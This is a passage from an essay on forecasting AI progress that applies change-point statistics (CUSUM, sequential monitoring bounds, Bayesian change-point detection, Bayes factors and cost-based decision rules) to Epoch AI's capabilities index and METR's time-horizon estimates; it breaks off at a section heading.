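The choice makes little difference for the next record, but two years ahead the random walk's margin is more than four times as wide. The random walk's interval for November 9 runs from 162.7 to 174.7, so Fable 5.2 falls inside it.

The ECI record weakly favors independent scatter around a line over a random walk. When results scatter independently around a line, a lucky high score makes one step large and the next one small, so neighboring steps have a correlation of −0.5. In a random walk, the correlation is zero. For the twelve steps between ECI records, it is about −0.5, but an estimate from so few steps is uncertain by about 0.3, and 21 months is too short to show whether the slope itself changes over time. A margin of 3 points seems reasonable for the next few months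 but much too narrow for two years.

A forecaster whose record is too short to estimate *K* can use a value from other technologies. Among those Farmer and Lafond studied, the ones that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. Their fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.55 for a technology whose cost halves every year, so a typical one-year forecast would be off by a factor of 1.7.

### Errors in the scores

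Epoch AI's interval is wider than the simple one because it also allows for error in the ECI scores. Epoch AI recalculated the index on 500 bootstrap samples, fitted a new frontier trend to each, and added the scatter around that trend. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined forecasts.

| Errors included | 90% interval for November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
|---|---|---|
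| Scatter around the line | 165.8 to 170.0 | far above |
| Scatter and the line's own error | 165.4 to 170.4 | far above |
| Those and errors in the scores (Epoch AI) | 164.4 to 173.9 | at the upper limit |
| Accumulating shocks (random walk) | 162.7 to 174.7 | inside |

Epoch AI's limit for November 9, interpolated from its weekly values, is 173.9. A published score of 174 could have been rounded from anything between 173.5 and 174.5, so the model's unrounded score could be above or below the limit.

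Epoch AI's interval suits a forecast of the score it will publish, but it is probably too wide for testing whether a model is off the trend. The four record models from 2026 each have a 90% interval about 6 points wide, or a standard deviation of about 1.8. If those errors were independent, the scores should typically miss the line by at least 1.8 points, but they typically miss it by 1. Much of the error is therefore probably common to all recent models. For example, refitting the index can stretch all the scores above GPT-5's together. A new model scored in the same fit would move with the others, so its distance from the line would hardly change. To allow for this, a forecaster could score the new model in every bootstrap sample, fit the line to the older models in that sample, and see how much the new model's distance from the line varies.

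Errors specific to the new model may be larger than the old scatter implies. The blog post *a benchmark is a sensor* gives a rough calculation for a single hard mathematics benchmark, the private version of FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The error is larger at 95% because the benchmark is nearly saturated. The ECI averages over many benchmarks, so its error should be smaller than a single benchmark's, but fewer of those benchmarks can still measure a model that is well ahead of the others.

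### Whether the index changed in between

Epoch AI's line uses scores from September 1, and the index changed its statistical method on November 4. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

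Scores at the top can change by more than the average. Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but Bogaart and colleagues put it at 169. The new method may not account for the whole difference, since the index also changes whenever Epoch AI adds benchmark results. Whatever the cause, a score from November isn't on quite the same scale as a line from September.

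If the changes raised Fable 5.2's score by 1 point, its score on the September scale would be 173, still 3.6 standard errors above the line, with a probability of 0.4%. If they raised it by 3 points, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, it would be 171, which is 2.2 standard errors above the line, with a probability of 5%. That result would still be unusual, but a forecaster who checked twenty new models would expect to see one like it.

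The new method's treatment of perfect scores matters more for strong models. The ECI formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9% before fitting. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, a model must be 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty for an expected score of 99.9%, but only 31 points above it for 99%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice of replacement value affects the index. Epoch AI limits the problem by requiring at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model it includes. The best check would be to refit the line to the thirteen older models on the November version and measure Fable 5.2 against that line.

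### What a second result adds

Even if the 6 points are real, they could come from an outlier, a level shift or a change of slope. A doubling of the pace right after Claude Fable 5 in June would have brought the ECI to 173.8 on November 9, almost exactly Fable 5.2's score. (Claude Mythos Preview raised the same problem on Anthropic's internal index, as "Anthropic's test for a doubled pace of progress" explains.) The explanations separate only later:

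| | November 9, 2026 | May 9, 2027 | November 9, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, then the old line | 174 | 175 | 182 |
| Level shift | 174 | 181 | 188 |
| Pace doubled in June 2026 | 174 | 188 | 202 |

Tracking only record scores makes the outlier hard to recognize. After a score of 174, no model on the old trend line could set a record until mid-April 2027. A return to trend would appear as five months without a new record, when three would normally have been set. Tracking the best new model each quarter, or every major release, is better because it includes models that don't set records.

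OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week after Fable 5.2 and roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the ECI. A record-only series might leave out GPT-6.2 Astra, but its score is useful evidence because the old line would have put it at about 168 too. A second high score makes it less likely that the first came from a peculiarity of one model, such as training that happened to suit a few benchmarks.

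The tie is much weaker evidence against a problem with the index, because Epoch AI scored both models on many of the same benchmarks with the same new method. It also can't distinguish a level shift from a faster pace, because models released a week apart should score nearly the same in both cases.

Checking results one at a time can also miss a lasting shift. If the ECI stayed 6 points above the old line, it would reach 176.1 by January 1, 2027, just below Epoch AI's upper limit of 176.4 for that date. A shift of that size could keep producing results just inside the interval. No single result would be surprising enough to reject the trend, but a long run of results near the upper limit would be very surprising. Monitoring methods add up the evidence from such runs.

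### CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 for factory inspection. The forecaster divides each new result's error by the standard deviation to get *z*, and then updates a running total:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ − *k*).

The total starts at zero, and the forecaster declares a break when it passes a threshold *h*. The forecaster subtracts the allowance *k*, usually half the shift they want to detect, from every error so that small errors don't build up. The total can't go below zero, because otherwise a run of low results years ago would delay the detection of a rise today. To detect a slowdown, the forecaster keeps a second total with the signs reversed.

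With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, errors of 0.8, 1.4, −0.2, 1.9, 1.1 and 2.3 standard deviations give running totals of 0.3, 1.2, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5 and 4.3. The total passes the threshold at the sixth result. Only the last error would be outside a 95% interval on its own.

With an allowance of 0.5 and a new record every 53 days, the average waits at different thresholds are:

| Threshold | Records between false alarms | Records to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
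|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 (6 years) | 4.4 (8 months) |
| 3 | 118 (17 years) | 6.4 (11 months) |
| 4 | 336 (49 years) | 8.4 (15 months) |

A threshold of 4 makes sense in a factory that measures hundreds of parts a day, but a forecaster tracking AI records might well prefer one false alarm every six years to a delay of more than a year.

However, one standard deviation on the ECI is only 1.16 points, or about a month of progress, and few forecasts depend on a difference that small. A doubled pace is much easier to detect because the error keeps growing. Each new record would be 2.1 points, or 1.8 standard deviations, further above the old line than the last. The total would usually pass even a threshold of 4 at the second or third record, about four months after the change.

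These figures assume that the forecaster knows the true line. The ECI line's slope has a standard error of 0.6 points a year, and by November 2026 an error of that size would put every new forecast off by about 0.7 points. That is 0.6 standard deviations, which is more than the allowance, so the total could climb to a false alarm without a break. The forecaster can instead refit the line before each new result and divide the error by the full standard error from the interval formula. If nothing has changed, errors calculated this way are independent and have the same spread, but after a real break the refitted line gradually follows the new trend, which makes later errors smaller.

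CUSUM also reacts strongly to outliers. Fable 5.2's error of 4.3 standard errors alone raises the total from zero to 3.8, just below the threshold. A forecaster who wants at least two results before declaring a break can cap every error at 3, so that one result adds no more than 2.5. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra as a second result would then bring the total to 5, which is above the threshold. But the cap doesn't help when both errors have the same cause, such as a change in the index.

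### A limit on false alarms over the whole future

Both CUSUM and an ordinary test repeated after each result will give a false alarm if the forecaster runs them for long enough. With a 90% interval and independent errors, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the next ten results falls outside the interval even if the trend holds.

In 1996 the economists Chia-Shang James Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a method that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. In one version, the forecaster adds up the standardized errors without an allowance or a reset, and declares a break if the sum after *j* new results is further from zero than

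√((*n* + *j*) × (*a*² + ln(1 + *j*/*n*))),

where *n* is the number of observations before monitoring began. The chance of ever crossing this boundary without a break is *e*^(−*a*²/2), so *a*² = 6 gives 5%. The boundary has to widen over time because a sum of random errors wanders further and further from zero, and it would cross any fixed limit sooner or later.

With thirteen earlier observations, the boundary is 9.2 after one new result, 10.7 after five and 12.3 after ten. If errors average one standard deviation, the sum takes 13 or 14 records, or about two years, to cross it. If the pace doubled, the sum would cross it at about the third record. Fable 5.2 adds 4.3 to the sum, and a second result like it would bring the sum to 8.6, still below the two-result boundary of 9.6. The formula is exact only when there are many earlier observations, so with thirteen the 5% is approximate.

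This method suits someone for whom a false alarm would be expensive, such as a company that would rewrite a long contract in response. The boundary keeps rising as monitoring goes on, so a break after five quiet years takes longer to detect than one in the first year.

### Estimating when the last break happened

Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, gives a probability of a break instead of an alarm. It keeps a list of possible run lengths, meaning the number of results since the last break, with a probability for each. When a new result arrives, the method does the following:

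1. For each run length, it predicts the new result using only the data since that break.
2. It multiplies the run length's probability by how probable the prediction made the actual result.
3. It moves a fixed share of the total, the assumed chance of a break at any one result, to a run length of zero. Every other run gets one result longer.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

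A simplified version for Fable 5.2 assumes that at each new result there is a 1 in 20 chance of a level shift and a 1 in 20 chance that the result is an outlier, and that both kinds of surprise have a standard deviation of 6 points around the old line. If a score then lands 6.1 points above the line, the probability is 44% for a level shift, 42% for an outlier, and 14% for ordinary scatter. The data can't separate a level shift from an outlier because the model predicts the same spread of scores for both.

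The probability of a shift would rise to about 98% if GPT-6.2 Astra's error were independent, because two outliers in a row at the same height would be a large coincidence. The errors are not independent, so the probability is lower, and the apparent shift could still be a change in the measure.

The starting assumptions matter most when there is only one surprising result. If the starting chance of a shift is 1 in 100, the 44% falls to 13%. This method's advantage over CUSUM is that the forecaster must state these assumptions openly and can use the probabilities to average the forecasts from the old and new trends. "How much evidence is enough" discusses how to choose the starting probability.

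### Simulated accelerations

The simulations by Ho and colleagues are the most direct test of how soon such methods could detect faster AI progress, because they include estimating capability from benchmark scores. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubled pace in two to three months, slightly sooner than the four months calculated above for CUSUM. But its false alarm rate averaged 38%, whereas CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would almost never give a false alarm in the first few years if the line were known. Much of the difference probably comes from their fixed threshold for the slope ratio, which isn't adjusted for the ratio's uncertainty, even though a slope estimated from two or three new models is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest that sequential tests might do better.

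They also varied how many models sped up. Detection was 27% faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did. If one company pulls ahead, detection may therefore be slower, because the other companies' models would show little of the change. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold or eightfold speed-up hardly any sooner than a doubling. The delay seems to depend mainly on how long it takes for enough new models to come out and be scored, which no statistical method can shorten.

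The simulations all used a sudden break, and Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration might be more continuous. A gradual change would take longer to detect. If the ECI's growth rate, currently 14 points a year, rose by 28% a year, as in the exponential fitted earlier, a CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would take seven or eight records, or a little over a year, to detect the change. The old line would be only 2 or 3 points too low by then, but the error would be growing by about 5 points a year.

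## How much evidence is enough

No single p-value threshold suits every decision about a break, although researchers often accept a result once its p-value falls below 5%. A p-value measures only how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed. The decision also depends on how well a break would explain the data, how likely a break was in the first place, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

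Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, give the example of a coin that lands heads five times in a row. For a fair coin, the p-value is 3.1%. The result is 32 times more probable with a two-headed coin than with a fair one, which is strong evidence. But it is only 1.17 times more probable with a slight bias from always starting the toss heads up, which is almost no evidence. The strength of the evidence also depends on sample size. By their approximation, a p-value of 1% from 50 observations means the data are 3.7 times more probable with an effect than without one. With 10,000 observations, the same p-value means the data are 3.6 times more probable without an effect, because a real effect would usually have produced a much smaller p-value in such a large sample.

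### From prior odds to a probability

Bayes' theorem combines the evidence with what the forecaster believed beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Epoch AI compared a bent line with a straight one and got a Bayes factor of 5.7. Multiplying the odds of a break before seeing the data (the prior odds) by this factor gives the odds afterward (the posterior odds). A forecaster who started at 4 to 1 against a break (a probability of 20%) gets posterior odds of 1/4 × 5.7 = 1.43, which is a probability of 1.43/2.43, or 59%. A forecaster who started at 19 to 1 against (5%) gets posterior odds of 0.3, a probability of 23%.

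The prior can come from the length of the record or from similar trends ("How much a long record should be trusted"), but it must cover the same period as the test. Epoch AI's record covers four years. If the chance of a break is 5% in any one year, it is about 19% over four years, so the starting odds should be about 4 to 1 against a break, rather than the 19 to 1 that applies to a single year.

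There may also be alternatives to the straight line other than a sudden break. Suppose a forecaster starts with 80% on a straight line, 10% on a bend and 10% on the exponential curve fitted earlier to the same scores. The exponential's Bayes factor against the straight line is 3.2, so the probabilities become 47% for the straight line, 34% for the bend and 19% for the exponential. The straight line is still the most likely of the three, but there is a 53% chance that the growth rate has changed.

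### Why 5.7 is a rough figure

Epoch AI calculated its Bayes factor from the difference in BIC between the two fits, which is 3.5 before rounding. Half of that difference is roughly the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, so the factor is about *e* to the power of 1.74, or 5.7. *Approximate Bayes factors for unit root testing* (2021) notes that this approximation generally has an error that persists even in large samples.

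The BIC shortcut also favors a change when the sample is small. A Bayes factor requires an assumption about how large the change was likely to be, and BIC in effect centers that assumption on the change found in the data. Aust and colleagues object that this uses the data twice. The small-sample correction they discuss reduces the Bayes factor for the 17 record scores to about 4.4.

BIC also treats the date of the break as an ordinary coefficient, which doesn't fully account for the search for that date. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood approach to multiple change-point problems* (2014) warns that BIC tends to find spurious breaks. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes a modified BIC that penalizes each break date three times as much as a coefficient. With that penalty, the ECI data favor the straight line by 3 to 1. The table shows how much the result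 depends on these choices.

| Calculation | Bayes factor for a break | Probability from 4 to 1 against | Probability from 19 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's BIC | 5.7 | 59% | 23% |
| Small-sample correction | 4.4 | 52% | 19% |
| BIC, corrected for correlated scores | 1.4 | 26% | 7% |
| Triple penalty for the date | 0.34 | 8% | 2% |

The triple penalty is probably too strict here, because it comes from models that can jump at the break, and lines that must meet there are less flexible. The p-value provides another check. Aust and colleagues cite a formula for the largest Bayes factor that a p-value *p* can support under a wide range of assumptions, 1/(−*e* × *p* × ln *p*). After allowing for the search, the p-value for the ECI bend was about 2% to 5%, which gives a maximum of 4.7 to 2.5. A factor between 1 and 4 therefore seems fairer than 5.7, and it would bring someone who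 started at 4 to 1 against a bend to even odds at most.

### When to act on a break

Let *p* be the probability of a break, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of recognizing a real break late, both measured against what the right decision would have cost. Acting on the break costs *F* if there was none, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Keeping the old range has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

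*p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*).

For a safety planner who loses four times as much by being late as by raising a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. For an investor whose losses are reversed, it is 80%. At a probability of 59%, only the planner should act, even if the two agree about the evidence.

The same rule shows how strong the evidence has to be. The Bayes factor needed is the prior odds against a break multiplied by *F*/*L*:

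| | Threshold | Factor needed from 4 to 1 against | Factor needed from 19 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planner | 20% | 1 | 4.75 |
| Equal costs | 50% | 4 | 19 |
| Investor | 80% | 16 | 76 |

None of the factors calculated for the ECI bend would be enough for the investor. The planner who starts at 4 to 1 is at the threshold before seeing any data.

The cost of lateness should cover only the time until the next chance to decide. Suppose the planner's loss builds up evenly over a year, and results due in three months will settle the question. Waiting for them would cost a quarter as much as a year's delay, which is the same as a false alarm, so the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. (One company's choice of threshold is covered in "Anthropic's test for a doubled pace of progress".)

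### Staying with the record or adjusting quickly

Many forecasters follow a general policy instead of doing this calculation each time. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) make the best-known argument for caution in *Golden rule of forecasting*. Their rule is to be conservative, meaning that a forecast should fit what people already know about the situation and about forecasting methods. They derived 28 guidelines from this rule, and 102 of the 105 papers they found with experimental comparisons supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline raised forecast errors by more than 40% on average.

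Several arguments for caution apply to suspected breaks in a trend. People give too much weight to recent, vivid events, and a belief that "things are different now" has contributed to speculative bubbles from Dutch tulips to dot-com stocks. Forecasters can also influence the answer by choosing where the data start. For example, one fertility model predicted a rise when it used 5 years of data and a fall when it used 30. Across eight papers, shrinking the trend of an unstable series toward no change reduced errors by 12% on average.

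But we can learn little about breaks from the two-fifths figure, because it averages over guidelines on many other subjects, such as how to combine experts' opinions. Armstrong and colleagues list no comparative studies for their guideline on using the longest series, or for the one on short-term and long-term trends that point in different directions. In their commentary *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) accept the main ideas but argue that forecasters shouldn't apply the rule automatically, since no extrapolation method suits every problem.

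Adjusting quickly makes most sense when a trend is young and its causes are changing, because the older data may describe a different technology and discarding them loses little. But using less data makes the estimate of the growth rate noisier. With the scatter of recent ECI records and a new record every 53 days, a slope estimated from four records has a standard error of 3.6 points a year, and a slope estimated from eight has a standard error of 1.2. The old rate gives the better forecast on average only if the true change in the rate is smaller than that error. If the pace rose from 7 points a year to 14, even four records would usually give a better estimate than the old rate. If it rose from 14 to 16, the forecaster would do better to keep the old rate until there were about six new records.

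Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was a compromise between the two policies. The 80th percentile was around 40 hours, close to what the 2025 doubling time implied, so Cotra gave growth at that pace or faster only about a one-in-five chance.

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 made that forecast look too low, though the estimate was uncertain. It favored a 135-day doubling time over a 210-day one by a Bayes factor of only about 1.6, because the two rates predicted similar horizons (7.0 and 6.1 hours). It was more informative about the starting point. Even with a 210-day doubling time, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 36 hours by the end of December. A forecaster can therefore update the current level quickly while remaining cautious about the growth rate.

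Armstrong and colleagues make an exception when causes change. They consider it wrong to shrink a trend when something important, such as a much better product, is about to strengthen it. They also thought that forecasting a slowdown in Moore's law, under which computer performance doubles about every two years, would require strong evidence that its causes had changed. In practice, the two policies differ mainly over how much evidence of a new cause is enough.

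### What a known cause adds

A known cause can raise the prior. If a forecaster had good reason, before seeing the scores, to expect reasoning models to speed up progress, even odds might be a better prior than 4 to 1 against. A factor of 5.7 would then give a probability of 85%, and a factor of 1.4 would give 58%.

A forecaster can also use a known event to date the break instead of searching for it. If the ECI bend is fixed in advance at the release of the first reasoning models in September 2024, BIC penalizes only one extra coefficient, and the factor rises from 5.7 to 7.2. The problems of small samples and correlated scores still apply to that figure.

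Timing can also rule out causes. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst points out that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers much. Those tools therefore can't explain the 2024 acceleration, although they could contribute to a later one.

Finally, a cause can indicate how long the change should last. Armstrong and colleagues recommend splitting a series into parts when different forces drive them. For example, highway deaths equal miles driven, which tend to grow, times deaths per mile, which tend to fall. In a test on nine series suited to this method, forecasting the parts separately reduced errors by 64%.

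### Should the reinforcement learning speed-up fade?

The same method supports an argument that the recent pace of AI progress is temporary. The computing used for reinforcement learning is the total used for training multiplied by reinforcement learning's share. Suppose the total grows fourfold a year and the share rises from 1% to 10% to 50% over two years. Computing for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second. In the third year it can grow at most eightfold, because the share can't go above 100%, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total. If this growth caused the shorter doubling times, they should lengthen again once the share is large.

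Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, adds that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on computing. Using data from OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord estimates that 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning is typically needed to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing to answer questions. Companies could manage such increases only because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient, in which case gains could continue after its share of computing stops rising.

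Growth in the ECI shows no sign of slowing through the middle of 2026. A line through the nine records from September 2024 to December 2025 in Epoch AI's data rises by 13.1 points a year. The next four records, from February to June 2026, were 0.0, 1.3, 2.7 and 1.8 points above that line. If growth had returned to 8.3 points a year in January, Claude Fable 5 would have scored about 158.6 in June, but it scored 162.5. No model beat that score in the 12 weeks to September 1. If records arrive at random at the usual rate of one every 53 days, about a fifth of gaps should be at least that long, though a forecaster expecting a slowdown might have seen this one as the start of it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 then set new records.

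The time horizon is less informative now that METR's estimates have become so uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast but getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who didn't consider any of them useful. Reinforcement learning may be a cause, since it works best where a computer can check the answer. But this evidence shows only that models are weaker on tasks that require judgment, and they could still be improving just as quickly on them.

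These data count against a slowdown that began by early 2026. They don't refute the argument, because the share may not yet be large enough, or another cause may now be sustaining growth. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, fast growth could continue after the gains from reinforcement learning shrink. Forecasters who rely on this argument should state when they expect the slowdown to begin, and give the argument less weight if that date passes without one.

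### Explanations found after the break

Finding a cause is easy once a trend has bent. If a development that could plausibly speed up AI appears every three months, five or six will fall by chance within Epoch AI's 17-month interval for the date of the ECI bend.

Raising the prior because of an explanation thought of after seeing the bend counts the bend twice. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4 to 1 against a break, sees the bend, thinks of a cause and moves to even odds. Multiplying those odds by 5.7 for the bend then gives an 85% chance of a break instead of 59%, although the bend was the only new information. The cause should change the prior only as much as it would have if the forecaster had not seen the chart.

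A later explanation can still gain support if it predicts something the forecaster hasn't yet checked, such as which benchmarks should show no speed-up. Writing down the case against it may also help. In an experiment that Armstrong and colleagues describe, people who listed reasons for and against their answers to general knowledge questions made 11% smaller errors in judging how likely they were to be right.

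### Writing the rule down in advance

The safest way to avoid choosing the evidence afterward is to write down the conditions for abandoning the range before the next result arrives. Suppose the last record was on the old ECI line, the next one is due in 53 days, and the only alternative is that the pace has just doubled to 28 points a year. The two forecasts differ by 2 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the planner and the investor both start at odds of 19 to 1 against the doubling, the planner needs a Bayes factor of 4.75, which means a score about 2.4 points above the old line. The investor needs a factor of 76, or a score about 4.8 points above it.

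A usable rule should include:

- the exact series and version, and which models count
- the old forecast for each future date, with its prediction interval
- the alternatives, their prior odds and the costs of both errors
- the score or probability at which the forecaster will act, and whether one result is enough
- what happens if the measure changes, such as refitting old and new models on the same version first
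- what the forecaster will do after declaring a break, and what would reverse the decision

For the ECI, the rule could also require a second high score from another company, because a single outlier could exceed the limits above. The planner might prepare after the first result and make expensive changes only after the second. The forecaster can revise the rule if new information arrives, but should date the revision, give the reason and keep the original, so others can see whether the rule changed before or after the result.

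## What to forecast once the range is dropped

A forecaster who drops an old range has to predict using data from after the break, and there is usually very little of it. Four months after a break in the ECI, there would be only two or three new records, too few to estimate a reliable slope.

### How much old data to keep

The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann analyzed this problem in a 2007 paper on choosing an estimation window, the stretch of past data used to fit a forecast. Including observations from before the break pulls the estimate toward the old value, which adds bias, but it also averages out more random scatter, which reduces variance. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so the best window often includes some data from before the break.

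Suppose an index's quarterly growth scatters independently around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average rose a year ago, so four quarters describe the new pace. If the change was *d* points and the forecaster averages the four new quarters with *m* older ones, the average squared error in the estimated pace is

(*m* × *d*/(4 + *m*))² + 4/(4 + *m*).

| Old quarters included | Change of 1 point | Change of 2 points | Change of 4 points |
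|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 2.76 | 10.44 |

After a change of 1 point, including four old quarters cuts the error by 25%, and including sixteen still reduces it. After a change of 4 points, including even one old quarter makes the estimate worse. Old data are therefore most useful when the change is small compared with the scatter and the new record is short.

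The right window depends on the size and date of the break, which the forecaster doesn't know. In this example, comparing the four new quarters with sixteen old ones would estimate the change with a standard error of 1.1 points, so it would be hard to tell a change of 1 point from a change of 2 points.

Pesaran and Timmermann also considered fitting the same model to several windows with different starting dates and averaging the forecasts. Every window includes the newest observations, so those get the most weight, and the forecaster doesn't have to date the break. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for three such windows, with 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. These are 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, which average 2.9, or one doubling every 125 days. After a large and obvious break, however, the older windows would bias the forecast toward the old pace.

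### Correcting for the latest error

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied a quicker remedy called intercept correction. The forecaster keeps the old model but adds its latest error to every new forecast. For the hypothetical index from the first section, adding the 15-point level shift to all later forecasts makes them accurate again.

The correction helps less after a change in slope. If the same index's yearly gain doubles to 20 points, the correction reduces the year-6 error only from 20 points to 10. Repeating the correction every year keeps the next year's error at 10 points instead of letting it grow. After an outlier, the correction makes the forecast worse, because it raises the year-6 forecast to 165 when the index returns to 150.

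Correcting also carries the latest result's random scatter into the next forecast. If the level has shifted by *d* and results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of *s*, the average squared error is *d*² + *s*² without the correction and 2*s*² with it. The full correction is therefore better only if the shift is larger than the scatter. A forecaster can instead add a fraction *w* of the latest error. The best fraction is

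*w* = *d*²/(*d*² + *s*²),

which is a half when the shift is as large as the scatter and 80% when it is twice as large.

AI forecasters often do something similar without a formula. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains one such revision. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above what the forecaster had expected, but that alone justified only a small change to the forecast, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations again, which justified a larger change.

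### Weighting the old and new trends

A forecaster who isn't sure whether a break has occurred can keep both trends and weight them by their probabilities, which come from the calculation in "How much evidence is enough". METR's new suite put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, in November 2025. For the table, we extended that figure at METR's three doubling times and gave them weights of 30%, 50% and 20%. (Part of the difference between the three comes from METR's change of tasks, as "Checking whether the measure has changed" explains.)

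| Doubling time | Weight | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 30% | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 131 days | 50% | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| 89 days | 20% | 92 hours | 1,571 hours |
| Weighted average of the hours | | 43 hours | 462 hours |
| Weighted average of the logarithms | | 36 hours | 249 hours |

The two averages use the same weights but treat the fastest trend differently. Averaging hours gives the largest number the most influence, so the 89-day trend contributes 43% of the one-year average and 68% of the two-year average, although its weight is only 20%. Averaging logarithms means averaging the number of doublings, so 92 hours counts as 1.3 doublings more than 37 hours rather than 55 hours more. Averaging the doubling times is also possible, but it is a mistake because it puts more weight on the slow trend, giving 142 days and a forecast of 32 hours.

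The average of the logarithms is usually closer than the average of the hours to the median, which the horizon has an even chance of exceeding. The average of the hours is appropriate if a cost or benefit grows in proportion to the horizon. Averaging logarithms assumes that each doubling of the horizon is a similar step in difficulty. For tasks longer than half an hour, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, which supports this assumption.

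The forecast also needs a spread. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, implies a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings in the starting point. The interval for the 131-day doubling time, 107 to 161 days, adds about 0.29 doublings over a year. The combined standard deviation is 0.6 doublings. If each of the three trends has that much error around it, the combined forecast for November 2026 has a median of 35 hours and an 80% interval of 16 to 94 hours. The 131-day trend alone would give an 80% interval of 22 to 63 hours, which leaves out the chance that the forecaster has chosen the wrong trend.

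An error in the starting point affects all three trends by the same proportion. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a mistake METR corrected in March had raised recent models' horizons more than earlier models', and that fixing it lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce the 37-hour forecast to 29 hours. But ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

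Forecasters can also combine different measures, which protects against a fault in any one of them. Averaging three doubling times from the same chart doesn't provide this protection. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) takes a weighted mixture of separate forecasts based on the time horizon, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). Uplift has the most weight, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to fully automated coding. The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

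### The ceiling of the task suite

METR has warned since May 8, 2026 that its horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then. All three forecasts for November are above that limit, so METR could not have used those tasks to determine which was right. The 89-day trend would have reached 16 hours in mid-April, the 131-day trend in mid-June and the 196-day trend at the end of September. A forecast that depends on a particular test should therefore state how the outcome will be determined if models exceed what the test can reliably measure.

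METR's next update, by Kinniment and colleagues, came out on November 20, almost exactly a year after Opus 4.5. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The 131-day trend predicted 37 hours, the long-run trend predicted 19, and an equal average over METR's three windows would have predicted 40. If a week means 40 hours, the result is close to the first and third forecasts and twice the second.

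That match is partly luck. "About a week" could mean anything from 30 to 50 hours, the new suite has different tasks, and most of its human completion times are estimates. But the long-run trend still looks clearly too slow, because it could be right only if the measurement were far off.

A good forecast of METR's measure can still be a poor forecast of useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October. Someone forecasting how much research AI will do inside a company should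 start from that company's own record, even though it is short.

### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

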